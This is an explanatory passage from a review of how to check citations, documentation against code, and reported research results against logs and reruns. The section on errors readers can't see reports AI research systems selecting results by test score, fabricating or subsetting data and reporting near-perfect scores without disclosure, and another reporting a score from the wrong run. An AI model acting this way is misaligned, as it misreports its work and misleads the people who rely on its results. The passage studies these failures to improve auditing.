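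At every depth, more than 92% of links worked and pages were on topic, so a reader who only clicked the links wouldn't notice the decline. Onweller and colleagues attribute it to information overload. That would fit Hirsch and colleagues' finding that agents make far more mistakes when they combine several documents than when they condense one. But the experiment doesn't isolate this cause, since an agent that searches more may also write longer reports with bolder claims. The starting points are also uncertain because Onweller and colleagues don't give the number of citations behind each percentage, and 78.6% could be as few as 11 out of 14. The steady decline from 10 calls onwards in Claude Opus 4.6 is better evidence than the size of the first drop in GPT-5.4.

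### A misplaced citation or an unsupported statement

A cited source may not support a statement because the writer chose the wrong source from the list, or because no source on the list supports it. The first problem requires correcting the citation, while the second requires finding new evidence or removing the statement. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Laban and colleagues, ICLR 2026) distinguishes the two by having a model compare every statement with every listed source, including sources the statement doesn't cite.

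Let cᵢⱼ be 1 if statement i cites source j, and 0 otherwise. Let fᵢⱼ be 1 if source j supports statement i, and 0 otherwise. Then

citation accuracy = Σ cᵢⱼfᵢⱼ / Σ cᵢⱼ

citation thoroughness = Σ cᵢⱼfᵢⱼ / Σ fᵢⱼ.

In one worked example, an answer makes seven citations, four of them correct, so its accuracy is 4/7. There are ten pairs in which a source supports a statement, and the answer cites four of them, so its thoroughness is 4/10. A third measure is the share of relevant statements that no listed source supports.

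The study tested public search and research products on 303 questions, with results as of 27 August 2025. The table shows the products the study classifies as deep research agents, along with GPT-5's ordinary web search.

| System | Statements no source supports | Citation accuracy | Citation thoroughness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 12.5% | 79.1% | 87.5% |
| Gemini deep research | 53.6% | 50.3% | 27.1% |
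| GPT-5 web search | 58.9% | 31.4% | 17.9% |
| YouChat ARI | 62.9% | 39.3% | 96.8% |
| YouChat deep research | 74.6% | 72.3% | 83.5% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 90.2% | 62.1% | 13.2% |
| Perplexity deep research | 97.5% | 58.0% | 9.1% |

Most of these products have changed since then, and some of the figures are doubtful. Venkit and colleagues give Gemini's citation accuracy as 50.3% in their table but 40.3% in their text. They also state that citation accuracy ranges from 40% to 80%, but two systems fall below 40%. For three of the seven systems, the shares of relevant statements and unsupported statements add up to exactly 100%, which is unlikely to happen by chance because the two measures are defined separately. The model's verdicts on support correlated moderately with human labels (0.62 on 100 comparisons). The difference between GPT-5 deep research and the other systems is large enough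 to remain despite some error of this kind, but such error could change the order of the others.

The study also left out about 15% of the web addresses because software couldn't read the pages, most of which were paywalled or missing. Leaving them out is reasonable when comparing products, but a checker of a single report can't skip them.

### Real papers that don't support the claim

Biomedical papers have stable identifiers, which makes it easy to separate invented references from misused ones. Jeong (2026), in *OpenBioRQ*, examined 4,863 citations by agents answering unresolved research questions. The agents were built on three open-weight models, GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4. Only 0.7% of the identifiers led to no record. Of the 4,649 citations to real records that Jeong's main judge assessed, 15.9% didn't support the claim.

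In one answer, an agent wrote that a vaccine's efficacy against symptomatic COVID-19 had remained at about 91%. The figure was roughly right and the agent named the right trial, but the identifier it gave belongs to an eye study that never mentions a vaccine. Because the identifier is real, checking only that it exists would not have caught the error.

The 15.9% of citations found not to support the claim depends heavily on the judge. GLM-5.1, which was also one of the models under test, gave that figure from titles and abstracts. Claude Opus 4.7, a judge from another developer, put it at 10.6%. The judges differed more over partial support, which GLM-5.1 found for 47% of citations and Claude Opus 4.7 for 28%. If partial support counts as a failure, only 37% of citations pass with GLM-5.1 as judge and about 61% with Claude Opus 4.7. When Jeong had a judge read the full text for 149 citations,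 16.1% didn't support the claim, so working from abstracts doesn't seem to have inflated the overall rate.

Jeong, who isn't a clinician, also labelled 50 citations without seeing the judges' verdicts. The sample deliberately included many doubtful cases. Jeong rejected 6, GLM-5.1 rejected 18 and Claude Opus 4.7 rejected 11. A common measure of such agreement is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

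where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance, so that 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. It was 0.29 between Jeong and GLM-5.1 and 0.51 between Jeong and Claude Opus 4.7, against 0.755 between the two models on the 118 citations from which Jeong drew the 50. Either the models reject citations that are good enough, or a non-expert accepts papers because they are on the right topic. Jeong leaves the question to medical experts, and until they answer it, "roughly one in ten to one in six" is a fairer summary than 15.9%.

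Jeong found and corrected two mistakes that are easy to repeat. When an overloaded index refused a request, the first version of the existence check counted the record as missing, which inflated the number of invented references more than tenfold. About 11% of the extracted "claims" were only fragments of references, and the judge returned "does not support" for these because there was nothing to assess.

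In the study, Jeong had a model write reference answers. Nearly all their citations led to real papers, but about 74% of those papers didn't support the claim. Anyone who built a test using such answers as the correct ones would be grading checkers against bad citations.

### Exact values and negative results

Claims in science and engineering leave less room for approximate support, because a paper either reports a specific value, such as a critical temperature of 39 K, or doesn't. *The Reliability Gap in Agentic Evidence Verification for Materials Science*, from ICLR 2026, tests general-purpose agents on 200 papers from SuperCon, a database of superconductors. In one task, agents extract several properties from the original PDFs, including their tables and figures, rather than from cleaned-up text. The agents often identified the right property or material but didn't reliably extract the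 exact value or cite a valid source for a correct answer. When a correct value has a bad citation, a reader who checks the source will conclude that the value is wrong.

The other task has agents search the live web for precedents, and it explicitly tests whether they can verify "negative results". That term can refer to two kinds of claim. "Researchers cooled this compound to 2 K and found no superconductivity" describes an experiment, so a paper can support it directly. "Nobody has reported superconductivity in this compound" describes the whole literature, so no single passage can establish it. A checker can only report where it searched, which terms it used and what it found. A verdict of "supported" would be too strong, because one overlooked paper could contradict the claim.

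### How good the judges are

Most of the figures above come from models that judge whether a page supports a sentence, so the judges' errors affect those figures. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, July 2026) tested eight such judges with the same method of extracting and scoring citations as Onweller and colleagues. Some researchers worked on both studies.

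In one study, researchers wrote a report on 25 topics, from beekeeping to black holes, and introduced errors into about 60% of its cited claims. One altered claim was that a Taylor series is a finite sum of terms. The cited textbook page is relevant because it covers Taylor series, but it doesn't support the claim because it defines them as infinite sums. Six models labelled the 624 claim-citation pairs, and a person reviewed every label and settled the 378 decisions on which the models disagreed. Two of the eight judges had also helped with the labelling, which may have favoured them slightly.

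| Judge | Relative cost | F1, relevance | F1, support | κ, support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49 | 0.866 | 0.750 | 0.701 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 0.700 | 0.726 | 0.675 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1.8 | 0.823 | 0.724 | 0.653 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.1 | 0.908 | 0.710 | 0.649 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9 | 0.746 | 0.708 | 0.632 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.5 | 0.888 | 0.671 | 0.580 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 0.819 | 0.670 | 0.615 |
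| GPT-OSS-120B | 1 | 0.851 | 0.649 | 0.590 |

*F1 here measures how well the judge identifies good citations*

The confidence intervals of all eight judges overlap on support, so the ranking means little, and paying 49 times as much brought no clear improvement. GPT-5-mini was best at judging relevance. All the judges were too strict on relevance, probably in part because the instructions asked whether the page provided "supporting information", which blurs relevance with support. All eight scored lower on the disputed relevance decisions.

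The judges rejected nearly all the negated claims and about 86% of those with the subtlest changes, such as crediting the wrong person or understating a number. Their usual mistake was to reject a good citation. When judging support, GPT-OSS-120B rejected 47% of the good citations and GPT-5.4-mini 18%. GPT-OSS-120B caught about 98% of the bad citations and GPT-5.4-mini about 86%, as calculated from the published F1 scores. Models tend to err towards approval in other kinds of checking, so this strictness may not carry over.

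A judge's error rates can shift a headline figure a long way. If a share p of citations is good, and the judge has catch rate c and false-alarm rate a, then it will pass a share

p(1 − a) + (1 − p)(1 − c).

A judge like GPT-OSS-120B would pass only 53% of citations even if all of them were good. The judge used by Onweller and colleagues can't have been that strict overall, since it passed 77% of Claude Opus 4.5's citations. But if it wrongly rejected 20% of good citations and caught 95% of bad ones, a measured score of 54% would mean that about 65% of the citations were good. Many of the models in that study may therefore have done somewhat better than their published scores. Strictness alone wouldn't explain why scores fell as the agents searched more, unless the judge was stricter with the longer reports.

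Leung and colleagues built their test from a single report full of deliberate errors, in which only 18% of the pairs counted as supported, so a judge's error rates may differ on ordinary reports. Two judges with similar F1 scores can also produce very different lists of flags.

### How often human authors misquote

People also cite sources that don't support their claims. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies in which researchers had compared about 32,000 quotations and references in medical texts with the originals. "Quotation" here means any claim attributed to a source, whether or not it repeats the source's wording. They estimate that 16.9% of quotations were wrong (95% confidence interval 14.1% to 20.0%) and that 8.0% had major errors.

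A major error seriously misrepresents the source. In one early study, authors claimed that immediate memory is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome and cited sources that didn't mention the condition. A minor error leaves the main claim standing, as when authors wrote "42 patients" but the source reported 42 abscesses in 40 patients. Error rates differ so much between studies that a new study could plausibly find a rate anywhere from 5% to 46%.

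The quotation error rate hasn't improved since the 1980s. The earlier estimate in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) was higher, at 25.4%, because many studies divided the number of errors by the number of references instead of the number of quotations. Authors often quote the same reference more than once, so this inflates the rate. Baethge and Jergas's newer review corrects for this, and the same correction lowers the estimate from the 28 older studies to 17.0%.

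The error rate among medical authors is the best available baseline for AI systems, though the comparison is rough. Jeong counted citations that don't support the claim at all, which resemble the major errors counted in the medical studies. If the two are treated as equivalent, the agents in *OpenBioRQ* failed in 10.6% to 15.9% of cases, compared with 8.0% for medical authors. The scores from Onweller and colleagues look much worse than the human rate, partly because their test fails a sentence for any unsupported detail and covers web pages on every subject. Human raters don't fully agree on these judgements either. Seven of the medical studies reported a kappa for agreement between raters, which averaged 0.73, slightly above the best of Leung and colleagues' judges.

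### A faithful citation of a mistaken source

None of these checks can show that the source is right. If the timer in the cache example had been faulty, the source would still support the claim that the cache cut the median read time by a quarter.

Errors can also pass through accurate citations. If a review article misquotes a clinical trial and a report cites the review accurately, a checker that opens the review will find the number and pass the claim. Baethge and Jergas found that 5.3% of medical quotations were secondary, meaning they cited a work that was itself quoting another, and note that secondary quotations have high error rates. A checker can catch some of these errors by checking whether the cited page reports the result itself or only repeats it, and opening the original if it only repeats it. If the error is in the original paper, the checker has to go to the data or the code.

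## Checking documentation against code

Reading the code often shows that a manual is wrong, but the line that confirms or contradicts a claim may be hard to find. Some claims are about promises, which the code may not record.

### How documentation and code come apart

Documentation is often out of date. *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) explains that programmers change code constantly but update documentation by hand, when they think of it, and often only in part. AI coding agents also usually change the code first. In *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, Gao and Chen (2026) examined sets of changes that agents had proposed to public software projects. When an agent changed code and documentation in separate steps, the code came first 82.5% of the time. The documentation is then wrong until someone updates it, which sometimes never happens.

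Baek and colleagues found an error similar to the retry example. The README of an image generator gave a fixed setting of 30 steps, while the program's default was 9. This was one of 81 errors, out of the 244 documentation errors they confirmed, in which the text no longer matched the program. Another 24 involved documents or names that no longer matched each other. For instance, the Italian page of Linux requirements still listed Rust 1.78.0 after the English page had moved to 1.85.0.

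Other documentation is wrong from the start. *CASCADE* (Kiecker, Sparka and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in a widely used Java library that tests whether a text starts with any of several others. Its documentation described the test as case-insensitive, but the test is case-sensitive. Someone had probably copied the sentence from the documentation of a neighbouring method.

Settings are hard to check because a program can take the same value from several places, such as its code, a configuration file or the command line, and the documentation may describe only one of them. Inadequate and outdated information is a major reason developers revise configuration documents in cloud systems, according to *An Evolutionary Study of Configuration Design and Implementation in Cloud Systems* (2021).

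Research papers also differ from their code, and *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) gives many examples. One paper describes training an image classifier on both original and artificial images, but the published code loads only the artificial ones. Another describes multiplying the values inside a neural network by a learned factor. The code first maps that factor to the range from 0 to 1, so it can shrink the values but never enlarge them. Writers leave out such steps to keep a paper readable, or change the code after writing the text.

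### The retry client, step by step

In the invented example, the report and the manual both give three retries, the source code has five, and the supplied configuration file turns retries off.

A checker that reads the manual returns "supported". Ten more checkers reading the same manual would probably agree with it.

A second checker opens the file that defines the client, finds `max_retries = 5`, and returns "contradicted" with five as the correction. The code is better evidence about the program, but this correction may also be wrong, and people are less likely to question it because it cites a line of code.

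A third checker follows the value through the program. It searches for every place that reads or sets `max_retries` and finds a function that loads the configuration file when the client starts. Values from the file replace those in the code, so a new installation shouldn't retry at all. To confirm this, the checker would have to verify that the installer copies the file and that nothing overrides it later. It would also have to check whether the underlying networking library retries failed requests by itself.

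Running a new installation shows what all these parts do together. Someone can install the client, change nothing, point it at a test server that rejects every request, and count the requests that arrive. Four requests would mean three retries, because the first attempt isn't a retry, and six would mean five. If only one request arrives, both the report's claim and the correction to five are false for a new installation. It would then be accurate to write that the manual specifies three retries and the code's built-in value is five, but the configuration file supplied with the client turns retries off.

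The Java method is a real case where one file isn't enough, because the code that compares letters is several calls deeper in the program. When Kiecker and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 mini whether the method and its documentation disagreed, it usually answered no. Their tool has the model turn the documentation into small tests, then runs them on the real code. Since a test can itself be wrong, the model also writes a new version of the method from the documentation alone. The tool reports a mismatch only if the real code fails a test that the new version passes, and the new version fails no test that the real code passes.

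In a test on 71 methods whose documentation was known not to match the code, and on the 71 corrected versions, the tool caught 21% of the mismatches and wrongly flagged 3% of the corrected versions. Asked directly, the same model caught between 29% and 67% but wrongly flagged between 19% and 58%, depending on the wording of the question and the amount of surrounding code supplied. Running the code made the flags much more trustworthy, but the tool still missed most of the mismatches. With nine correct methods for every mismatched one, only 39% of its flags were right.

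### What models miss when they compare a paper with its code

Baumgärtner and Gurevych first released their collection of mismatches between papers and code in January 2026 and later added newer models to the test. They count a mismatch only if it changes the method in a meaningful way, and they distinguish three types:

- In a *difference*, the code does something other than what the paper describes.
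- In a *paper omission*, the code contains an important step that the paper leaves out.
- In a *code omission*, the paper describes a step that the code lacks.

They exclude ordinary bugs, as well as wrong defaults that a user can change to the paper's values. An error like the one in the retry client would probably not count, so the results are weak evidence of how well models find such errors.

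Of the 635 mismatches, 92 are real. Users reported 42 of these on the code's GitHub page, and 50 come from papers by researchers who tried to reproduce someone else's work. Baumgärtner and Gurevych selected 124 candidates by hand. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then checked each against the paper and code, and a person settled the cases where the models disagreed, which left 92. This checking may have removed some real mismatches that neither model could detect even when told where to look, which would make the test easier than real checking.

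The other 543 mismatches are synthetic. GPT-5 altered the code of 204 papers so that it no longer matched the text, usually by changing a few lines in one file. Nearly half of the synthetic mismatches come from fields outside computer science, such as physics and statistics, while the real ones come mostly from AI research. Paper omissions make up 32% of the real mismatches and 12% of the synthetic ones.

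Each model received a paper and its code in one prompt and listed the mismatches it found. Another model, GPT-OSS 20B, judged whether the list included the known mismatch. The table shows the eight best of the 22 models, along with their results when they saw only the code.

| Model | Real | Real, code only | Synthetic | Synthetic, code only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 41.3% | 29.3% | 70.0% | 51.0% |
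| GPT-5 Mini | 46.7% | 23.9% | 64.3% | 39.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.7% | 25.0% | 56.4% | 42.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 42.4% | 17.4% | 47.1% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.1% | 18.5% | 48.4% | 33.1% |
| GPT-5 Codex | 27.2% | 12.0% | 48.6% | 28.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 41.3% | 22.8% | 44.0% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.8% | 17.4% | 41.4% | 28.5% |
| Average | 39.9% | 20.8% | 52.5% | 36.3% |

*Share of known mismatches found*

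The best model found 43 of the 92 real mismatches (46.7%) and GPT-5 found 38, so the order at the top depends on very few cases. GPT-5 did unusually well on the synthetic set, probably because it had written those errors itself. Scores on the two sets are closely correlated (0.94), so synthetic errors are useful for comparing models, but the real set is a better guide to how much a checker will miss.

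All eight models did worst on paper omissions. Across both sets, they found 28% to 52% of these, compared with 46% to 70% of code omissions. A checker can use the paper as a checklist for finding code omissions, since the code should include every step the paper describes. Paper omissions are harder to find because code is full of details that papers normally leave out, and the checker has to work out which of them the paper should have mentioned. Long inputs also made mismatches harder to find. GPT-5 found 78% of mismatches when all the relevant code came within the first 32,000 tokens of the prompt, but 51% when some of it came after 131,000.

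A model can find some mismatches without seeing the paper, since the code often comes with a README that summarises the paper, and the model may have read it during training. A correct report therefore doesn't prove that the model compared the code with the paper it was given. Removing the paper hurt performance less on the synthetic set, perhaps because the lines GPT-5 altered often clash with a comment or name it left unchanged.

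The table gives catch rates but no precision, because nobody has a complete list of the mismatches in these papers. When a model reports something that isn't on the existing list, the report may be a false alarm or a real mismatch that nobody had noticed. Baumgärtner and Gurevych checked 224 such reports on 20 papers by hand. They confirmed 94% of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 86% from GPT-5 and 67% from GPT-OSS 20B. After they added the important new finds, the list for these papers had 129 mismatches, and each of the three models had found between 41% and 56% of them. These catch rates are probably still too high, because the list leaves out any mismatch that all three models missed and nobody had reported before.

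Flags from the better models were thus usually worth following up, but a report with no flags meant little.

### Searching from both ends

A checker can always catch more errors by flagging more functions, but its warnings soon become useless. *DocPrism* found that models with ordinary prompts flagged 90% to 97% of functions as inconsistent with their documentation. Its method flagged 14% to 19%.

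*Dude* (September 2026) tries to find more mismatches without so many false alarms. Its first search goes from the paper to the code, so it can't find steps that the paper omits. To find those, a second search starts from the code. One agent picks out notable steps, and another looks for each of them in the paper.

The two searches produce different false alarms. Papers describe methods in general terms, so an agent starting from the paper may assume one way of carrying out a step and object when the code uses another valid one. To prevent this, a second agent finds more exact wording in the paper, and the first then checks the code again. An agent starting from the code tends to report trivial details, such as how the program sets up its environment, so a filter checks whether each step matters to the particular paper. For instance, storing a model's numbers in a more compact format is essential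 in a paper about shrinking models but may be a side issue in a paper about a new model design.

The system and four simpler methods ran on the 92 real mismatches from *SciCoQA*.

| Method | GPT-5.4, found | GPT-5.4, precision | DeepSeek V4 Pro, found | DeepSeek V4 Pro, precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 58.7% | 91.5% | 52.2% | 84.2% |
| One agent told to search both ways | 64.1% | 84.3% | 64.1% | 77.6% |
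| Several agents in a debate | 59.8% | 93.2% | 67.4% | 80.5% |
| Several agents searching both ways, no safeguards | 75.0% | 74.2% | 73.9% | 76.4% |
| Dude | 80.4% | 93.7% | 75.0% | 93.2% |

With GPT-5.4, these percentages mean that the single agent found 54 mismatches and Dude found 74, each with 5 false alarms. Several agents working without the safeguards found 69 but raised 24 false alarms. Across four models, Dude's gain over a single agent was largest for paper omissions, averaging 28.5 percentage points, which suggests that the second search works as intended. When the researchers removed the filter, precision with GPT-5.4 fell to 74.3%.

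Dude's 80.4% isn't comparable to the 46.7% that Baumgärtner and Gurevych reported, because the later study used newer models and a different judge. Even a single agent in the later study found 58.7%. The precision figures also leave out correct reports of mismatches that weren't on the list, and the researchers used Gemini 3.1 Pro to help decide which reports were invalid or trivial.

Another test used 20 recent papers from outside the collection. Dude made 45 valid reports and 3 invalid ones, while the single agent made 29 valid and 3 invalid. Using several agents without the safeguards produced 46 valid reports but 21 invalid ones. The test did not measure what share of the existing discrepancies each method found.

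### Answers that only seem to come from the code

Suppose a programmer changed a client's retry limit to five but left a comment above it that says "Retry up to three times." A checker could copy the number from the comment and cite the correct file. Its report would look like a check of the code, although the evidence came from documentation.

*Code-QA-Bench* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, May 2026) separates documentation from code by removing the documentation. Software deletes all comments, docstrings (descriptions that programmers write inside functions), README files and manuals from a project, leaving the code that runs unchanged. Four models answered questions about ten well-known Python projects under three conditions: without access to the project, with the stripped code, and with the full project. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 1.

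| Type of question | No project | Code only | Code and documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 528 questions answerable from the code | 0.500 | 0.857 | 0.864 |
| 100 questions that depend on documentation | 0.629 | 0.860 | 0.931 |

*Average scores of the four models*

Access to the code made the largest difference to scores. Documentation added 0.071 to scores on the questions that depend on it and almost nothing on the others. The models scored 0.5 or more without opening any files. They had learned about these famous projects in training, so a correct answer about such a project is weak evidence that a checker looked anything up.

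The agent that wrote the reference answers began with a passage of documentation and then explored the code, so its answers could include facts that appear only in the documentation. For the first type of question, another model compared each answer with the stripped code and removed or rewrote whatever it couldn't confirm there. This makes the small difference of 0.007 less informative, because Zhang and colleagues had selected the content of these answers to be recoverable without documentation.

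The benchmark doesn't measure what models do when documentation and code disagree, the most important case for a checker. But the method is easy to adapt by asking a checker the same question twice, once with the full project and once with a copy stripped of documentation. If the answer changes from three retries to five, the first answer probably came from the documentation. Stripping leaves function names and any text the program prints, so a reference to three retries in a help message would remain.

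Agents may not check code against documentation unless someone asks them to. Gao and Chen studied 557 recorded sessions in which developers used coding agents. Among 3,033 occasions when an agent read, searched for or wrote documentation, they found none in which it explicitly checked the code against the text. Agents ran a test within three actions of consulting documentation 0.5% of the time, compared with 2.2% at other moments. The recordings don't show all of a model's reasoning, and programming is a different task from verification. Still, anyone who asks for a code check should also ask which files the checker opened and which lines it relied on.

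### Promises that the code doesn't contain

In the cases so far, the documentation was usually wrong about the code. Sometimes the documentation correctly describes what the program should do, but the code doesn't do it.

In *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (September 2026), Arman and Molybog built a small program that decides whether a user may do something. The code checks rules in the order it receives them and applies the first that fits. Only the written description gave the intended behaviour, in which rules with higher priority come first and, if two have equal priority, a rule that denies access overrides one that allows it. They deliberately chose a weak model and asked it to add a function that implements the intended behaviour.

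The model failed all three attempts with the code alone and succeeded in all three with the description. Two other programs built on the same principle gave the same result. Arman and Molybog then replaced their description with documentation a tool had generated from the code. This documentation correctly described the program as taking rules in the order given and ignoring priority. The model failed all four attempts with it, because the program was supposed to do the opposite of what the code did.

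The researchers wrote these programs so that nobody could infer the intention from the code. The experiment therefore shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are. On ordinary programming tasks, documentation didn't help a model that could read the code. It solved 33 of 58 tasks from the problem report alone and 29 with a short description added, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers withheld the relevant source file in a test on 11 files, a full description raised the share of tests passed from 8% to 71%. Documentation that only restates the code can substitute for it when the code is unavailable, but adds little for a checker that has the code. A statement of intent can add information that the code doesn't contain.

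A mismatch between documentation and code doesn't show which one needs correcting. The Java library's developers corrected the documentation, but the access program's code should change. For the retry client, either could need correcting. If the manual's three retries are a commitment to customers, the other two numbers are bugs, and "the client should retry three times" is true even though the client doesn't.

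Finding a mismatch between documentation and code by reading them reveals a potential problem, but doesn't show that the program will fail when someone runs it. *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks* (2026) makes this point about skills, which are packages of instructions and code for AI agents.

Some apparent mismatches come from misunderstanding what the documentation is for. In 14 of the 81 false alarms that Baek and colleagues examined, the tool treated an example or a deliberately partial list as if it were meant to be complete. In another 12, it flagged harmless differences, such as two ways of writing the same thing. The largest group, 32, were plausible errors that predated the change under review. Counting those as correct would raise the tool's precision from 75% to 85%.

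### Choosing the record

The right record depends on what the claim is about.

| The claim is about | Check it against | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What a document states | That document, in the right version | "The manual specifies three retries" |
| What the designers intended or guaranteed | The specification, contract or design notes | "A rule that denies access should win" |
| What the code contains | The code of the release in question | "The built-in value is five" |
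| What the program does once installed | The code, configuration and libraries, then a new run | "A new installation doesn't retry" |
| How researchers obtained a result | The paper and the code they used, searched from both ends | "They trained on both sets of images" |
| What an outside library or service offers | The version that the program uses | "Users can log in with their X account" |

In the last example, also from Baek and colleagues, the documentation of Spring Boot, a toolkit for building Java applications, left the social network X out of its list of login providers. A separate library that Spring Boot relies on does support X, and a checker had to open that library to find the omission.

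Research code found online may not be the code behind the paper. Some of the projects Baumgärtner and Gurevych collected are other people's reconstructions of a method. Knowing that a reconstruction differs from the paper helps anyone who plans to build on it, but it doesn't show that the paper misdescribes the original work. Even with the original code, a checker needs the data, logs or a new run to confirm the reported numbers.

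Many claims can be read in more than one way. "The client retries three times by default" could describe the default documented in the manual, the value built into the code or the behavior of a new installation, and the answer can differ between them. A checker should give a separate verdict for each reading and name the record and version it used, so that the writer can choose the claim they meant to make.

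## Checking reported results against data, logs and new runs

A paper might report that a program labels photographs with 92% accuracy and publish code that matches its description of the method. The 92% may still come from an older version of the program or the best of thirty attempts, or it may not come from a run at all.

### Errors that readers can't see

A program that has trained on some of its test photographs can label them from memory, which raises its score. This overlap is called *data leakage*. A paper may still describe its training and test sets as separate because its authors believe they are.

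Selective reporting is just as hard to spot. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, studied two AI systems that run experiments and write papers about them. In one test, each system had to choose the best of five finished experiments. The researchers then swapped the test scores so that the experiment with the worst training results had the best test score. One system, The AI Scientist v2, had never chosen that experiment before the swap, but chose it in 49% of 200 trials afterwards. Choosing an experiment by its test score inflates the reported result even if the score is genuine, and readers may never learn about the other experiments.

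Luo and colleagues gave the same system datasets in which 20% or 30% of the test labels were deliberately wrong, so a sound method should have scored at most about 80% or 70%. In five of 20 runs, the system used only part of the data or made up its own, and in four of those it reported scores between 97% and 100%. Some of the resulting papers didn't mention that the system had changed the data.

A script may also compute a different metric from the one the paper names. Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026), in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, give a constructed example in which a paper reports root mean squared errors of 0.80 and 0.60 in a table, but its script prints 0.64 and 0.36. These are the squares of the published values, so the script probably leaves out the square root. Dong, Zhang and Zheng also warn that a script may rebuild a table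 from previously saved numbers. Such a script reproduces the table whether or not any experiment produced those numbers.

### Tracing a number back to a run

For the photograph program, a checker would first look for the 92% in the logs (the records a program writes as it runs) and note which code, data and settings produced it. If the program saved its answers, the checker can compare them with the correct labels and recompute the accuracy. This takes seconds and reveals a wrong formula, but it can't reveal leakage, which would already have made the saved answers more accurate. To find leakage, the checker has to search the training set for test photographs. A full rerun may take days, so it makes sense to do these quicker checks first.

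Finding a reported number in the logs doesn't verify it, because the number may come from a different run. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) audited 75 papers written by five AI research systems. One paper reported a score of 25.39 for a program that actually scored 22.79. The records did contain 25.39, but it was the score of another version of the program, run to test the effect of changing one component.

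Reruns rarely give exactly the same number, so the checker also needs a tolerance. Meng and colleagues ran each scoring program five times and accepted a relative difference of up to

max(1%, 3σ / |s̄|),

where s̄ is the mean of the five scores and σ their standard deviation. If the mean is 100 and the standard deviation 2, the tolerance is 6%, and a score that someone has inflated by 5% passes. It's therefore best to set the tolerance before seeing the new result. Dong, Zhang and Zheng ask authors to state one for each table and figure, along with the command to run, the expected output and the running time.

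Very small numbers need special care. Another researcher of the same name, Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, planted errors in reports on 74 small scientific programs and then reran the programs. The reruns missed four errors because the outputs were close to zero. By default, the comparison function in NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, treats a and b as equal if

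|a − b| ≤ 10⁻⁸ + 10⁻⁵|b|.

A reported value of 10⁻⁹ therefore matches a true value of 10⁻¹², although it is a thousand times too large.

Finally, the checker should record what it couldn't run. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Text*, set out to audit 188 repositories (collections of code, reports and results) produced by AI research agents, but had to set aside 92, mostly because datasets or trained models were missing. For the rest, their checker distinguishes "mismatched" from "blocked". In one case, it obtained an image-quality score of 30.66 instead of the reported 32.24. The file that should have held the trained model contained a web page, so only the last stage of the program could run. The checker correctly returned "blocked", since the new score couldn't be used to judge the original result.

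Failed checks of this kind are common. When Dong, Zhang and Zheng used an AI agent to audit 133 tables and figures in 36 papers accepted at a conference, 85 checks failed. In 68 of these cases, the agent judged that the authors had nothing to explain or repair. The authors may, for example, have stated that the data were private or that a full run would take too long. Three of the 48 successful checks led to a request for an explanation or repair.

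### The same checker with and without the logs

Luo and colleagues also measured how much it helps a checker to see a paper's logs and code. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model from 2025, to look for four problems in papers by the two AI systems. For each problem, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had it. The checker saw either the paper alone or the paper with its logs and code. The table gives the catch rate followed by the false-alarm rate.

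| Problem | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable choice of test datasets | 67% / 52% | 87% / 42% |
| Data leakage | 47% / 56% | 83% / 22% |
| Misuse of metrics | 42% / 44% | 76% / 29% |
| Selecting results by test score | 32% / 25% | 67% / 27% |
| Overall | 47% / 44% | 78% / 30% |

When the checker read only the paper, it did about as well as chance. Adding the logs and code made it useful, though still not accurate. If one paper in ten had a given problem, about 22% of the checker's flags would be correct with the logs and code, compared with about 11% with the paper alone.

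Part of this gain came from the design of the test. Leakage was rare in the systems' own work, so the researchers planted it by changing the code and logs. If the text of the paper stayed the same, a checker reading only the paper could not have detected the change. The result for selection is more informative because the systems do select by test score on their own. The catch rate for selection doubled, with almost no change in false alarms. The checker received logs and code together, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

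Shen and colleagues (September 2026) adapted this checker to a newer model, GPT-5.4, and compared it with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and with their own system, ReAgent. All three had access to the code, so the study doesn't repeat the comparison of checking with and without it. People had found code that conflicted with the report in 28 of the 96 repositories that could be audited. The counts below are derived from the published accuracy and catch rates.

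| Checker | Conflicting repositories caught | Consistent repositories wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues' checker, adapted | 28 of 28 | 66 of 68 |
| Codex | 19 of 28 | 47 of 68 |
| ReAgent | 23 of 28 | 16 of 68 |

The adapted checker flagged 94 of the 96 repositories, so its perfect catch rate means little. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Luo and colleagues designed the checker to find flawed methods, and a report can correctly describe a flawed method. But the result shows that a newer model with access to the code can still be a poor checker. ReAgent uses the same model but first lists the report's claims and links each one to the relevant code, which leaves less room for general objections.

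AI reviewers also seem to use code when they have it. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, a 2026 study of reviews of Nature-family papers, several scientists praised AI reviewers for reading the code and finding discrepancies. One credited a reviewer based on Gemini 3.0 with discovering data leakage. These are individual comments, so they don't show how often such reviewers are right.

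### Auditing papers written by AI

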